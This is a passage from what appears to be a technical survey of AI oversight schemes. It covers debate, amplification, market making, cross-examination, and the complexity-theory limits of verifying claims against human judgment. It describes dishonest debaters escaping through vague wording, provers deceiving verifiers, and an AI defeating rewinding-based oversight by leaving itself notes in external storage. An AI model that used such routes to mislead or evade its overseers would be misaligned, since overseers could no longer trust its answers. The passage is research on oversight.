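Both players used a search program rather than a trained model. The program explored 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so their play was probably close to optimal. The liar had to name a digit at the start, but the researchers ran the game for all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if the liar won with any of them. They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

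| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar commits to a digit | Honest player wins, liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the liar commit made a large difference, because the liar could no longer change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. Most of the lies that still succeeded involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. This is probably because the players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

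However, the contest doesn't account for all of the improvement over random pixels. A single honest player who chose all six pixels would probably also have helped the judge a lot, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

The experiment doesn't test the PSPACE claim either. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but these images were all the same size and every game lasted four or six moves. Recognising a digit is also easy for a computer that can see the whole image. The researchers deliberately limited the judge's information rather than its computing power, so that debaters who knew more than the judge could stand in for debaters who could think better. Even with six pixels and strong play on both sides, the liar won on about one image in nine, which can't happen in the theorem, where the judge's rule fits the problem exactly.

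More recent experiments with language models haven't confirmed that extra rounds help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the second model improved the judge's verdicts by about 7 to 16 points on a standard accuracy measure in three of five combinations of models, and made no difference in the other two. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal didn't measurably change the results.

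This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a single objection can be decisive in these tasks. If the objection is an input on which a program fails, the judge can check it without hearing a reply. To test whether longer debates give real judges more power, researchers would need questions whose objections are hard to check.

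## Amplification, cross-examination and market making ranked by class

Debate is one of several schemes for training AI systems on questions too hard for the people supervising them. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended Irving and colleagues' analysis of debate to other schemes and ranked them by the problems they can handle in theory. Several ranked above debate. But the ranking assumes that training produces perfect models, and readers disagreed about whether a high rank counts in a scheme's favour.

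### Hubinger's method

Like Irving and colleagues, Hubinger replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. He puts no limit on the model M or its training, so M is optimal for whatever objective the scheme sets, however much computation that takes. During training, H can query M as an oracle.

A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any optimal model answers every instance correctly. H doesn't need to be able to check the answers. If a scheme accesses EXP, someone who knew the model was optimal could trust its answer to any problem in EXP. Hubinger notes that even debate reaches only NP if we count only the answers H can verify without assuming optimal play.

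### The schemes

The simplest scheme is imitation, which trains M to answer as H would. A perfect imitator of H can do exactly what H can, so imitation reaches P.

**Amplification** lets the human use the model, M, while answering. Suppose a lawyer must decide whether a 300-page contract contains a conflict. She asks M about the first half, the second half, and conflicts between the two, then combines the replies. Developers train M to imitate her combined answer, and she uses the improved M in the next round. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the human working with M. The training aims to make M answer exactly as Amp(M) does.

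A model that achieved this would behave like an enormous tree of people, each of whom can delegate questions to others further down. Paul Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *weak* HCH, people send each other ordinary text, which they have to read in full. In *strong* HCH, the text can also contain pointers to other texts of any length.

Amplification does not require employing a whole tree of people. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a second model learns the human's part, which is only to pick subquestions and combine the answers. This should take much less data than learning a whole task. A more serious doubt is whether hard questions can always be split up. The paper argues that this is realistic for complex tasks, but Hubinger points out that amplification would fall short if some tasks need sudden insight that no tree of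 people can reproduce.

In **recursive reward modelling**, the human scores answers instead of writing them. She evaluates an AI's work with help from an AI trained in the same way, a reward model learns to predict her scores, and developers train the AI to score as highly as possible. This is at least as powerful as amplification in Hubinger's analysis. H can work out an answer with M's help and then score M by how close it comes to that answer, so the optimal M gives the same answers as it would under amplification. (Approval-based amplification, which trains M directly on H's scores, works the same way.)

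**Market making** uses one model to predict what H will conclude and another that is rewarded for finding arguments that change the prediction. The prediction is like the price in a prediction market, and the second model is like a trader who profits from information that moves it. Training is complete when no argument changes the prediction.

H can also accept arguments that cite the predictor's answers to other questions. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of an invoice with 1,000 items. H reads the price of a single item directly, and otherwise accepts only arguments of the form "The total is z, because the predictor gives x for the first 500 items and y for the rest, and x + y = z". If the predictions for both halves are right but the predicted total is wrong, the arguer can cite them to correct the total. By induction from single items, the correct predictions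 are the only ones that no argument can change.

Finally, **debate with cross-examination** lets each debater question separate copies of the other. The updated ranking is:

| Class | Schemes shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
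| R | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

The proofs give lower bounds, so a scheme may be more powerful than its row shows. Hubinger's first list had amplification and recursive reward modelling at PSPACE, but six days later he moved them up to EXP because he had found a better proof. Debate is an exception because it is known not to go beyond PSPACE.

The order of the rows therefore doesn't show that cross-examination is stronger than amplification. If no question in the weak HCH tree exceeds some fixed polynomial length, an exponential-time program can tabulate the answers to all of them, so weak HCH can't go beyond EXP. But nobody has proved that EXP differs from NEXP.

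### How amplification reaches PSPACE and then EXP

The easiest way to see that amplification reaches PSPACE is to give H a quantified Boolean formula and these instructions:

- If the formula starts with "there is an x", ask M about the formula with x true and with x false. Answer "yes" if M says "yes" to at least one of them.
- If it starts with "for all x", ask the same two questions and answer "yes" only if M says "yes" to both.
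- If there are no quantifiers left, evaluate the formula without M's help.

Take the true formula from the discussion of debate:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z)

H asks two questions about this formula, one with x true and one with x false. The person handling the first question asks about both values of y, hears "yes" each time and so answers "yes". The answer to the second question is "no", but one "yes" is enough to satisfy "there is", so H answers "yes".

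An optimal M always answers as H would with M's help. H can evaluate formulas with no quantifiers without help, so M is right about those. If M is right about all formulas with k quantifiers, H's instructions give the right answer for formulas with k + 1, so M is right about those too. By induction, M is right about every formula. With 100 variables, the tree has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ people at the bottom, but each person asks at most two questions. TQBF is complete for PSPACE, so amplification can solve every problem in PSPACE.

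In Hubinger's own proof, H uses M to simulate a program instead. H reads a snapshot of the program's memory, carries out one step, asks M how the program will end from the new snapshot, and repeats M's answer. The program can run for any finite number of steps, but its memory must be polynomial in size so that H can read the snapshot.

To reach EXP, H has to avoid reading the whole snapshot, so each question is about a single cell, such as "What is in cell j after step i?" The answer depends only on what was in the cell after step i − 1 and what the program was doing nearby. H asks M for those facts and applies the program's rule. At step 0 the memory contains just the input, so H needs no help. The same induction as before, this time on i, shows that an optimal M is right about every step. A program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can fill far more memory than H could read, but H can easily read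 i and j, which have at most 31 digits each. Hubinger first found this argument for market making, and a commenter on his essay sketched it for weak HCH as well.

An ordinary debate can't use the same trick. If Alice makes a false claim about a cell, Bob could trace the error back one step at a time, but this might take 2¹⁰⁰ turns. Halving the run each time would take only 100 turns, but Alice would have to state the entire memory at the halfway point, and neither she nor the judge has room for that.

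### Cross-examination and NEXP

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe an informal version of this problem in debates between people. At OpenAI in late 2019, they had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who found the physics confusing. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using words too vague to pin down.

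One debate concerns an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning protects the step under attack, and the honest debater has only 250 characters to explain the switch.

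Cross-examination removes this choice. The honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, as it was when it made the claim, a question such as "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack. Whatever it answers, one of the two steps is false, and the honest debater attacks that one. If the opponent later switches to the other meaning, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's answer. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes, such as a teammate who answers without having heard the later part of the debate. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice.

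The proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP uses the same idea. Suppose a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, and a small circuit returns any clause when given its number. Alice claims that some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies all the clauses. She can't write the assignment down, and the judge couldn't read it. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Bob gives the number of a clause that he says Alice's assignment fails.
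2. The judge looks the clause up with the circuit, and Alice states the values of its few variables.
3. Bob may ask fresh copies of Alice, who know nothing about his choice of clause, for the value of any of these variables.
4. Alice loses if her values don't satisfy the clause or if a copy contradicts her.

If the formula is satisfiable, Alice chooses one satisfying assignment in advance and all her copies answer from it, so Bob can't find a flaw in their answers.

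Now suppose the formula can't be satisfied. The answers that fresh copies of Alice would give to every possible question still define an assignment, even though nobody writes it out, and this assignment must fail at least one clause. Bob names that clause. If Alice gives the same values as her copies, the judge sees that the clause fails. If she changes a value, a copy contradicts her.

For a small example, take these four clauses, which no assignment satisfies together:

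(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

If Alice could choose values after seeing which clause Bob had picked, she could satisfy any clause. But if her copies answer that x and y are both true, Bob picks the last clause, and she must either accept that it fails or contradict a copy.

Random answers don't save her. If the copies disagree about a variable, Bob can treat the more common answer as her commitment. Whenever she departs from it, each fresh copy has at least an even chance of contradicting her, so ten questions expose her with a probability of at least 99.9%. It doesn't help if the copies agree on a lie beforehand either, since every assignment fails somewhere. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is complete for NEXP, so the method works for the whole class. (Complexity theorists had already reached NEXP with two separately questioned provers, but their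 proof fails for some oracles.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who later used cross-examination to reduce the number of human judgments needed, require the copies to be independent and unable to communicate. This is easier to arrange for software than for people, but it isn't automatic. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, get independent answers from a single AI by restoring it to a saved state between questions. They emphasise that the guarantee fails if the AI has access to external storage that isn't restored with it, because it could leave itself notes there.

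The proof also requires Bob to know how Alice's copies would answer about an exponential number of variables, which he can't find out by asking. If he picks a clause without knowing these answers, Alice can prepare an assignment that satisfies it, and if he picks at random, he might succeed only once in 2¹⁰⁰ debates. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows everything the other knows. One commenter objected that two copies working on different sides of a question could spend their effort on different things. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights, like two outputs of one network.

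But if each debater can predict the other, training might never converge. Barnes and colleagues compare the game to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. Each player needs to be predictable to its teammate and unpredictable to its opponents, which is impossible because all four players are copies of one another. Barnes and colleagues think the formal version of the cross-examination game has no equilibrium. If so, the assumption that training finds optimal play is questionable even for models with unlimited computing power.

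### Pointers to texts that nobody can read

The schemes in the last row of the table rely on pointers, which are short labels for texts that may be far too long to read. Someone who receives a pointer can open the text at the marked place, read a little, and write a new text that contains further pointers.

This lets H run a program with any amount of memory. The memory is like a chain of cards, each with one symbol and pointers to its neighbours. H reads the card at the program's current position, carries out one step, and asks M how the program will end from there. This takes H the same effort whether the chain has ten cards or 10³⁰. Because memory is no longer limited, amplification with strong HCH can solve every problem in R.

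The proof doesn't extend to programs that may run forever, because the induction is on the number of steps the program has left. If the program never stops, M could answer "yes" about every stage or "no" about every stage. H would repeat the answer in either case, so both models would be optimal.

Irving described how two competing debaters could reach RE by using pointers into a table of unlimited size. For instance, Alice could commit to a table that records every step of a program's run, one per row, and Bob could point to a place where a row doesn't follow from the one above. The judge would only have to compare a few neighbouring cells. But Irving calls this construction silly, because no real computer will have unlimited memory. The pointers would also become too long for the judge to read. He also doubts that R is the right class for market making, since the analysis leaves out practical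 limits on human data.

A similar objection partly applies to NEXP. No computer could store an assignment with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so a real debater could commit to one only if it had a compact rule for computing each entry when asked.

### Is a larger class good news?

One commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that the high classes weaken the safety case for these schemes. An optimal model would have to solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do in practice except on small instances, so real models will never be optimal. The existing safety arguments are about optimal models, so they don't show that the models people actually train would be safe. This objection relies on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ when applied to debate, but it needs no conjecture for schemes at EXP and above, because P and EXP provably differ.

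Another commenter replied that results about the optimum are still useful. He trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it would find the best behaviour with unlimited data and computing power, even though it will never have either. He also thought the classes shouldn't be taken literally as a description of people, since he can solve tiny instances of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P.

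A third reader pointed out that an AI can be very useful even if it only solves problems in P. For example, it might invent a fast program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, a problem that was always in P but for which nobody had written a good program.

Hubinger answered that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that they could reasonably be read as "something like analogies" that help compare how powerful the schemes are in theory. He agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't see this as necessarily bad for a scheme, but thought it meant researchers have to find guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

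Irving argues for schemes that reach a higher class. Human judges are unreliable, and he expects such schemes to give them more help in noticing a model's problems, other things being equal.

But the feature that puts amplification in a higher class than debate also makes it more sensitive to mistakes. In a debate, the judge follows one line of argument down to something she can check. In the EXP proof, H relies on M's answers about the previous step, which rely on its answers about the step before, and so on. If each of a million answers in a row has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, and the proof allows much longer chains.

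Circular reasoning is another danger. Suppose one person in the tree judges a contract by asking whether its drafter is reliable, and the next judges the drafter by asking whether the contract is sound. M could consistently answer "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. The formal proofs avoid this because every question leads to a shorter formula or an earlier step, but ordinary questions have no such order. A debater can at least point out a circle short enough to fit into the debate.

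The commenter who defended results about the optimum also found these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate. The proofs for amplification and market making simulate a program step by step, which he doesn't expect any of these schemes to do in practice. The proof for debate narrows down a disagreement, which is the reason to hope that real debates will favour honesty. By that standard, cross-examination's place in the table is better justified than those of the schemes around it, because the copies that catch Alice changing a variable do the same job as the copy that says what "the iceberg" means.

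## Human judgement as an oracle

Debate and cross-examination protect the judge only if a second AI argues well against the first. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier can check claims using one untrusted prover, but its proof requires a mathematical formula for what the verifier is checking. Nobody has that formula when the standard is a person's opinion, so the theorem doesn't show that the second AI is unnecessary.

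### How a single prover reaches PSPACE

The proof relies on **arithmetization**, which translates logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", then "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For 0s and 1s, the arithmetic gives the same results as the logic. But the verifier can also put in numbers like 3 or 7, which mean nothing in logic. A false claim that is hard to spot among the 0s and 1s shows up at almost all of these other numbers.

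Take the formula from the discussion of debate, without its quantifiers:

(x or y) and (not y or z)

The translation turns it into a polynomial:

p(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

Adding up p over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1 gives the number of assignments that make the formula true, which is four. Suppose the prover claims that it's five. The verifier could test all eight assignments here, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰, so it needs a method that doesn't go through them. It works with remainders after division by a prime number, say 101. (Mathematicians call such a system of numbers a finite field, and each number in it a field element.) The protocol goes as follows:

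1. The verifier asks for the sum over y and z only, as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 2x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, for a total of 4. The prover needs a total of 5, so it has to send something else, such as 3x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 22 and the true one gives 15, so the prover is now committed to a false claim about the sum at x = 7. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0, so just one choice in 101 would have let the prover off.
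3. They do the same for y and then for z. Each time, the values of the new polynomial at 0 and 1 have to add up to the number the prover is already committed to.
4. Once every variable has a value, for example x = 7, y = 3 and z = 5, the prover's last claim is about the single number p(7, 3, 5). The verifier works this out from the formula. It is (−11) × 13 = −143, or 59 as a remainder, and the verifier rejects if the prover gave a different number.

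This works because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. In the example the degrees are 1, 2 and 1, so a lying prover succeeds with probability at most 4/101. A real protocol would use a much larger prime. With 100 variables, degrees of up to 100 and a 20-digit prime, the probability is at most one in 10¹⁵.

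If the claimed sum is zero, the protocol proves that no assignment makes the formula true, which is a coNP claim with no known short witness. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan extended this to the whole polynomial hierarchy, and Shamir then extended it to quantified formulas with any number of alternations. "For all x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" combines them by the rule for "or". Each quantifier can double the degree of the polynomial, so Shamir's protocol has extra rounds that reduce the degree without changing the values at 0 and 1.

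### The step that needs a formula

Now suppose the formula contains a question to a person. A contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and O(x, y) is a lawyer's answer to whether clause xy is unreasonable, with 1 for "yes". The protocol runs as before until the last step, when the verifier needs the value of O at (7, 3). The contract has no such clause, so the verifier can't get this value by asking the lawyer.

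Aaronson and Wigderson observe in *Algebrization* that the verifier in this kind of protocol uses its description of the formula only in the last step. But the earlier rounds only reduce the prover's claim to one number, and they establish nothing unless the verifier can check that number.

One can give the missing value a definition. The simplest polynomial that agrees with the lawyer on all four clauses is

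Õ(x, y) = O(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + O(0,1)(1 − x)y + O(1,0)x(1 − y) + O(1,1)xy

Õ(7, 3) equals 12·O(0,0) − 18·O(0,1) − 14·O(1,0) + 21·O(1,1), so to calculate it the verifier has to ask the lawyer about every clause. If the clause numbers have n bits, that generally takes 2ⁿ questions, which is the work the protocol was supposed to avoid. With an ordinary formula, the verifier can work out the polynomial from the formula's structure, but here it has only the lawyer's answers. The prover can offer a value for Õ(7, 3), but the verifier has no efficient way to check it.

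A theorem **relativizes** if it still holds when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. It is false for some oracles, so even a cleverer protocol that avoided the polynomials in the known proof couldn't make it hold for all of them.

### One false answer among N

Suppose a contract has N clauses and the prover claims that a lawyer would judge an even number of them unreasonable. The claim would be of no use to a client, but it makes a good test case because changing the lawyer's answer about any one clause reverses the result.

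The simplest approach is for the prover to submit a list of all N answers. The verifier can easily check that the number of "yes" answers in the list is even. If the true number is odd, a list that passes this check must contain at least one false answer, but it may contain only one. A verifier who asks the lawyer about q randomly chosen clauses catches a single lie with probability q/N. With 10,000 clauses and 100 questions, that is 1%. To catch the lie two times in three, the verifier would have to ask 6,667 questions.

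Questioning the prover more cleverly can't improve on this by much. Suppose the lawyer's answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses and their true parity is odd. A cheating prover can pick one clause at random and act as an honest prover would if the lawyer had given the opposite answer about it. In that imagined situation the claim is true, so by completeness the verifier accepts with a probability of at least 2/3. The verifier can tell the imagined situation from the real one only by asking the lawyer about the chosen clause. Nothing in the prover's messages reveals which clause that is, so the verifier's q questions to the lawyer include it with a probability of at most q/N. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with a probability of at least 2/3 − q/N. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so q has to be at least N/3, or 3,334 questions for the 10,000 clauses, no matter how many rounds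 the verifier and prover talk.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, used a version of this argument to prove that IP is smaller than PSPACE relative to a random oracle. A random oracle's answer to each question is chosen by a coin toss and then stays fixed. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of length n. A program with little memory can solve this by asking every question in turn and using one bit to record whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd. An interactive verifier has time to ask only polynomially many questions, so for large n there is some question that it hardly ever asks. Any given verifier is wrong for at least a third of the possible oracles at each sufficiently large n. Its chance of being right at every length is therefore zero, and since there are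 only countably many verifiers, with probability one none of them works.

Chang and colleagues also showed that some coNP claims have no interactive proof relative to a random oracle. In their example, the questions are grouped into blocks, and the claim is that no block gets "yes" for every question. This is a problem for oversight because "there is no flaw anywhere" is the same kind of claim.

These results concern exponentially many answers, more than any court or company will collect. A contract has a few thousand clauses, and a polynomial-time verifier could ask the lawyer about all of them, but the overseer wants to ask about far fewer. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol allows this for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if a computation asks a random oracle many questions and its output depends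 on all the answers being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the result holds even if the protocol only has to resist provers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers often relax soundness this way, which often makes much shorter proofs possible. The relaxation doesn't help here because, as the parity example shows, a prover needs almost no extra computing power to pretend that one answer was different. Chiesa and Liu had already found limits in 2020 for proofs that the verifier reads in only a few places, and the 2026 paper cites related results going back to 1988.

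If the verdicts came from a known formula instead of a lawyer, the prover could state how many of the 10,000 clauses are unreasonable and prove it with the summing protocol. Fourteen bits are enough to number the clauses, so the protocol would take 14 main rounds, and the verifier would evaluate the formula once. The obstacle with the lawyer is that each answer is a separate fact, which the verifier can't learn anything about from the other answers, rather than the number of verdicts.

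The same weakness affects more practical claims than the parity of legal opinions, such as "This contract contains no unreasonable clause." If exactly one clause in 10,000 is unreasonable, a prover who denies it has the same q/N chance of being caught. Sampling can easily refute other claims, such as that at least 80 of 100 medical studies are sound when only 40 are. The theorem rules out a method that works for all computations and all oracles, and later protocols avoid this limit by restricting which computations they accept or by requiring the oracle to have a special mathematical structure.

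### An opponent who knows where to look

With an honest opponent, the judge can solve the parity problem by asking the lawyer one question. Alice submits the list of N answers, Bob names one that he says is false, and the judge asks the lawyer about that clause. If Bob is right, Alice loses. If he objects to a true answer, the lawyer confirms it and he loses. The judge needs only one opinion whether the contract has 100 clauses or a million, as long as Bob can predict the lawyer well enough to find the false answer. If he can't, and names a clause at random, the chance of catching the false answer is again one in N.

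The debate theorem still holds when an oracle is added, for much the same reason. In the quantified-formula game, Alice and Bob only set variables to "true" or "false". The judge then puts these values into the formula, which turns each query to the lawyer into an ordinary question about a clause. In the version with snapshots of a program's memory, the players narrow their disagreement to a single step. If that step includes a query to the lawyer, the judge asks her the same question. In both games, the judge can use the lawyer's answers without knowing how she arrives at them.

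(This assumes that the PSPACE program can only ask questions of polynomial length. Aaronson and Wigderson report a long dispute about that. If exponentially long questions were allowed, the program could ask things that no polynomial-time verifier has time to write down, and IP would fall short of PSPACE for a trivial reason. The polynomial limit also makes more sense when a person has to read the questions.)

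Chang and colleagues describe a version of the snapshot game that makes Bob's contribution clear. A coin toss, instead of Bob, decides which half of the run to challenge. The verifier still checks only the last step, with the oracle's help if necessary. Even if the prover's claim is false, the coin may pick a half about which the prover told the truth. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the coin may have to land the right way 100 times in a row, so the verifier might catch the lie only once in about 10³⁰ attempts.

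They use this protocol to study a class called IPP, in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half, however small the margin. IPP equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. In this sense, a single prover can reach PSPACE even when the standard is human opinion, but the evidence is far too weak to use. If Bob plays optimally, he picks a false half every time, which makes the same check decisive.

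### The relativization heuristic

Complexity theorists used to see relativization mainly as an obstacle. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others, so no proof that relativizes can settle the question. In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser published an oracle relative to which coNP isn't contained in IP, and for a while theorists took this as a sign that coNP isn't contained in IP without an oracle either. Arithmetization excited theorists partly because it got past this obstacle.

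For oversight, a proof that fails to relativize is a disadvantage. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The verifiers in AI safety are people, who resemble oracles because one can ask them questions but has no circuit diagram of them to translate into polynomials. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, which is another reason to prefer guarantees that hold for any oracle.

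The AISI team also compared what it takes to reach three classes with and without this requirement, using two more theorems from the literature on interactive proofs.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning two or more provers who can't communicate once the questioning starts. The provers may lie, and they may agree on a story beforehand. Like a detective who interviews suspects in separate rooms, the verifier gains power because no prover knows what the others have been asked. This proof also encodes the problem as polynomials over a finite field. Chang and colleagues found that MIP is strictly smaller than NEXP relative to a random oracle.

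**MIP\* = RE**, which Ji and colleagues proved in 2020, covers the case where the separated provers share quantum-entangled particles. Entanglement doesn't let them send messages, but it lets them coordinate their answers in ways that are otherwise impossible. The verifier can then check any true claim that a given program eventually halts, however long the program runs. This proof doesn't relativize either.

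| Class | Enough without an oracle | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, possibly malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate, possibly colluding | Two competing provers who can each question copies of the other |
| RE | Two such provers who also share entangled particles | Two competing provers with pointers into a memory of unlimited size |

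The last column contains debate, cross-examination and the pointer scheme, all of which depend on optimal play. The protocols in the middle column protect the verifier even if every prover is lying. The AISI team left open whether two cooperating provers could reach PSPACE relative to every oracle without also reaching NEXP, but thought it unlikely.

They also qualified the heuristic, admitting that they hadn't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. They said a useful application that broke the rule could be good news, because methods that don't relativize are often more powerful. The rule is for messy settings where something like a human verifies the answers. If a program can check them, as in work by Amit and colleagues on training models to prove their own answers correct, arithmetization is available again. A result that relativizes can still be useless. A shared oracle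 represents the limits of human intuition but not those of machine intuition, for which Brown-Cohen and Irving use a second oracle.

The proof that IP falls short of PSPACE relative to an oracle also calls for caution because it concerns random oracles, whose answers are independent of one another. A lawyer who objects to clause 17 will probably object to an almost identical clause 40, so her opinion of one is evidence about the other. In 1981 Bennett and Gill suggested that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without any, an idea known as the Random Oracle Hypothesis. The hypothesis is false because IP equals PSPACE when there is no oracle, and Chang and colleagues concluded that results about random oracles don't reliably predict what happens without one. By the same reasoning, a protocol that fails with a random oracle could still work with people.

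A protocol that uses regularities in human judgement would need a description of them precise enough to use in a proof. A dishonest AI might be able to exploit any error in that description. A protocol that relativizes needs no such description, which seems a good reason to prefer it even though human judgement isn't random.

One shortcut would be to train a neural network to predict the lawyer's answers and use it in her place. A network is a circuit with known contents, so the verifier could arithmetize it, and a single prover could then prove what the network would output for all 10,000 clauses. But the proof would only establish the network's answers, so any mistake the network makes about a clause would carry over into the proven result.

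### Algebrization

In a middle case between a formula that the verifier can read and an oracle that only answers ordinary questions, the verifier can ask for the value of the polynomial Õ at any point, including (7, 3). The last step of the summing protocol then works again. In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson generalized this idea as **algebrization**, short for "algebraic relativization". The containment of one class in another algebrizes if it holds for every oracle O and every low-degree polynomial that extends O, when the first class has access to O and the second has access to the polynomial.

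Aaronson and Wigderson proved that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP both algebrize, so a verifier who can query Õ, a low-degree extension of the oracle O, can check any claim in PSPACE^O with one prover and any claim in NEXP^O with two. They also showed that settling P versus NP will take methods that don't algebrize, so arithmetization alone won't be enough.

Access to Õ can be astonishingly powerful. In the polynomial for the four-clause contract, setting x and y to ½ gives each of the lawyer's answers the same weight, ¼. So Õ(½, ½) is a quarter of the number of unreasonable clauses. (Among remainders after division by 101, ½ is 51, because 2 × 51 leaves a remainder of 1.) In general, as Juma and colleagues pointed out,

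sum of all 2ⁿ answers = 2ⁿ · Õ(½, …, ½)

If the prime is larger than the number of clauses, a verifier can therefore find out how many clauses are unreasonable, and whether that number is even, with a single question about Õ and no prover. Without Õ, the same problem takes at least N/3 opinions even with a prover's help. The assumption that somebody can answer questions about Õ is thus very strong, and for some problems it makes the prover unnecessary.

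Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, object that the definition of algebrization doesn't apply to most types of statement and that nobody has made explicit what an algebrizing proof is. Two proofs with algebrizing conclusions could also conceivably combine into a proof whose conclusion doesn't algebrize. These problems make the definition hard to use as a general test for whether a new protocol will work with a given kind of oracle.

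The assumption is realistic for some oracles. Chen and colleagues note that a standard method extends any database to a low-degree polynomial, so whoever holds all the entries can calculate the polynomial's value at any point. They see protocols for such oracles as a first step towards protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A lawyer's judgement has no such ready-made extension. She might answer if a verifier asked her about clause (7, 3), but there is no reason to expect her answers to such questions to fit a single polynomial.

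## How many human judgements a debate needs

The debate theorem holds for any oracle, so it applies to a lawyer's opinions as well as to formulas. But it guarantees only that the judge's work is polynomial, and it doesn't limit the debaters' work at all. In the prime-counting debate, an honest player may need about 10³⁰ steps. Two later results give tighter bounds on the work involved, one on the number of questions the judge has to ask a human and the other on the number of bits the judge has to read.

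An overseer can't save effort by skimming, as the career of Robert Moses shows. Moses, who shaped much of modern New York, held no elected office, but he drafted state laws and hid a few phrases in them that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed these laws didn't notice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses this example to argue that someone who wants to trust a law drafted by an AI would need expert lawyers to check all of it. It would take less work to involve an equally skilled opponent of Moses, who knows where to look.

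### Three costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate **doubly-efficient** if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The name comes from earlier work on handing a computation to an untrusted machine and checking the result in less time than the computation took. They measure three costs:

- **Debater time** is the number of steps an honest debater needs.
- **Verifier time** is the number of steps the judge needs.
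- **Oracle queries** are the questions the judge puts to a person.

T is the number of steps it would take to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. Some of those steps may be human judgements, so checking everything by hand could take up to T questions to a human. The aim is to keep debater time close to T while the number of questions stays the same however large T gets.

As before, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If the true answer is "yes", Alice must win with probability above one half when she follows the protocol, whatever Bob does. If it is "no", the same must hold for Bob. The honest debater must do this in polynomial time even if the liar has unlimited computing power, which formalises the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

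*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) points out that, in exchange, the method solves a more limited class of problems than the original debate. T must now be polynomial, so the method covers P^O and, with some help, NP^O, rather than all of PSPACE.

### Pointing to one step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes this plan:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
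2. Keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, measured final exam results and have no clear methodological flaws.
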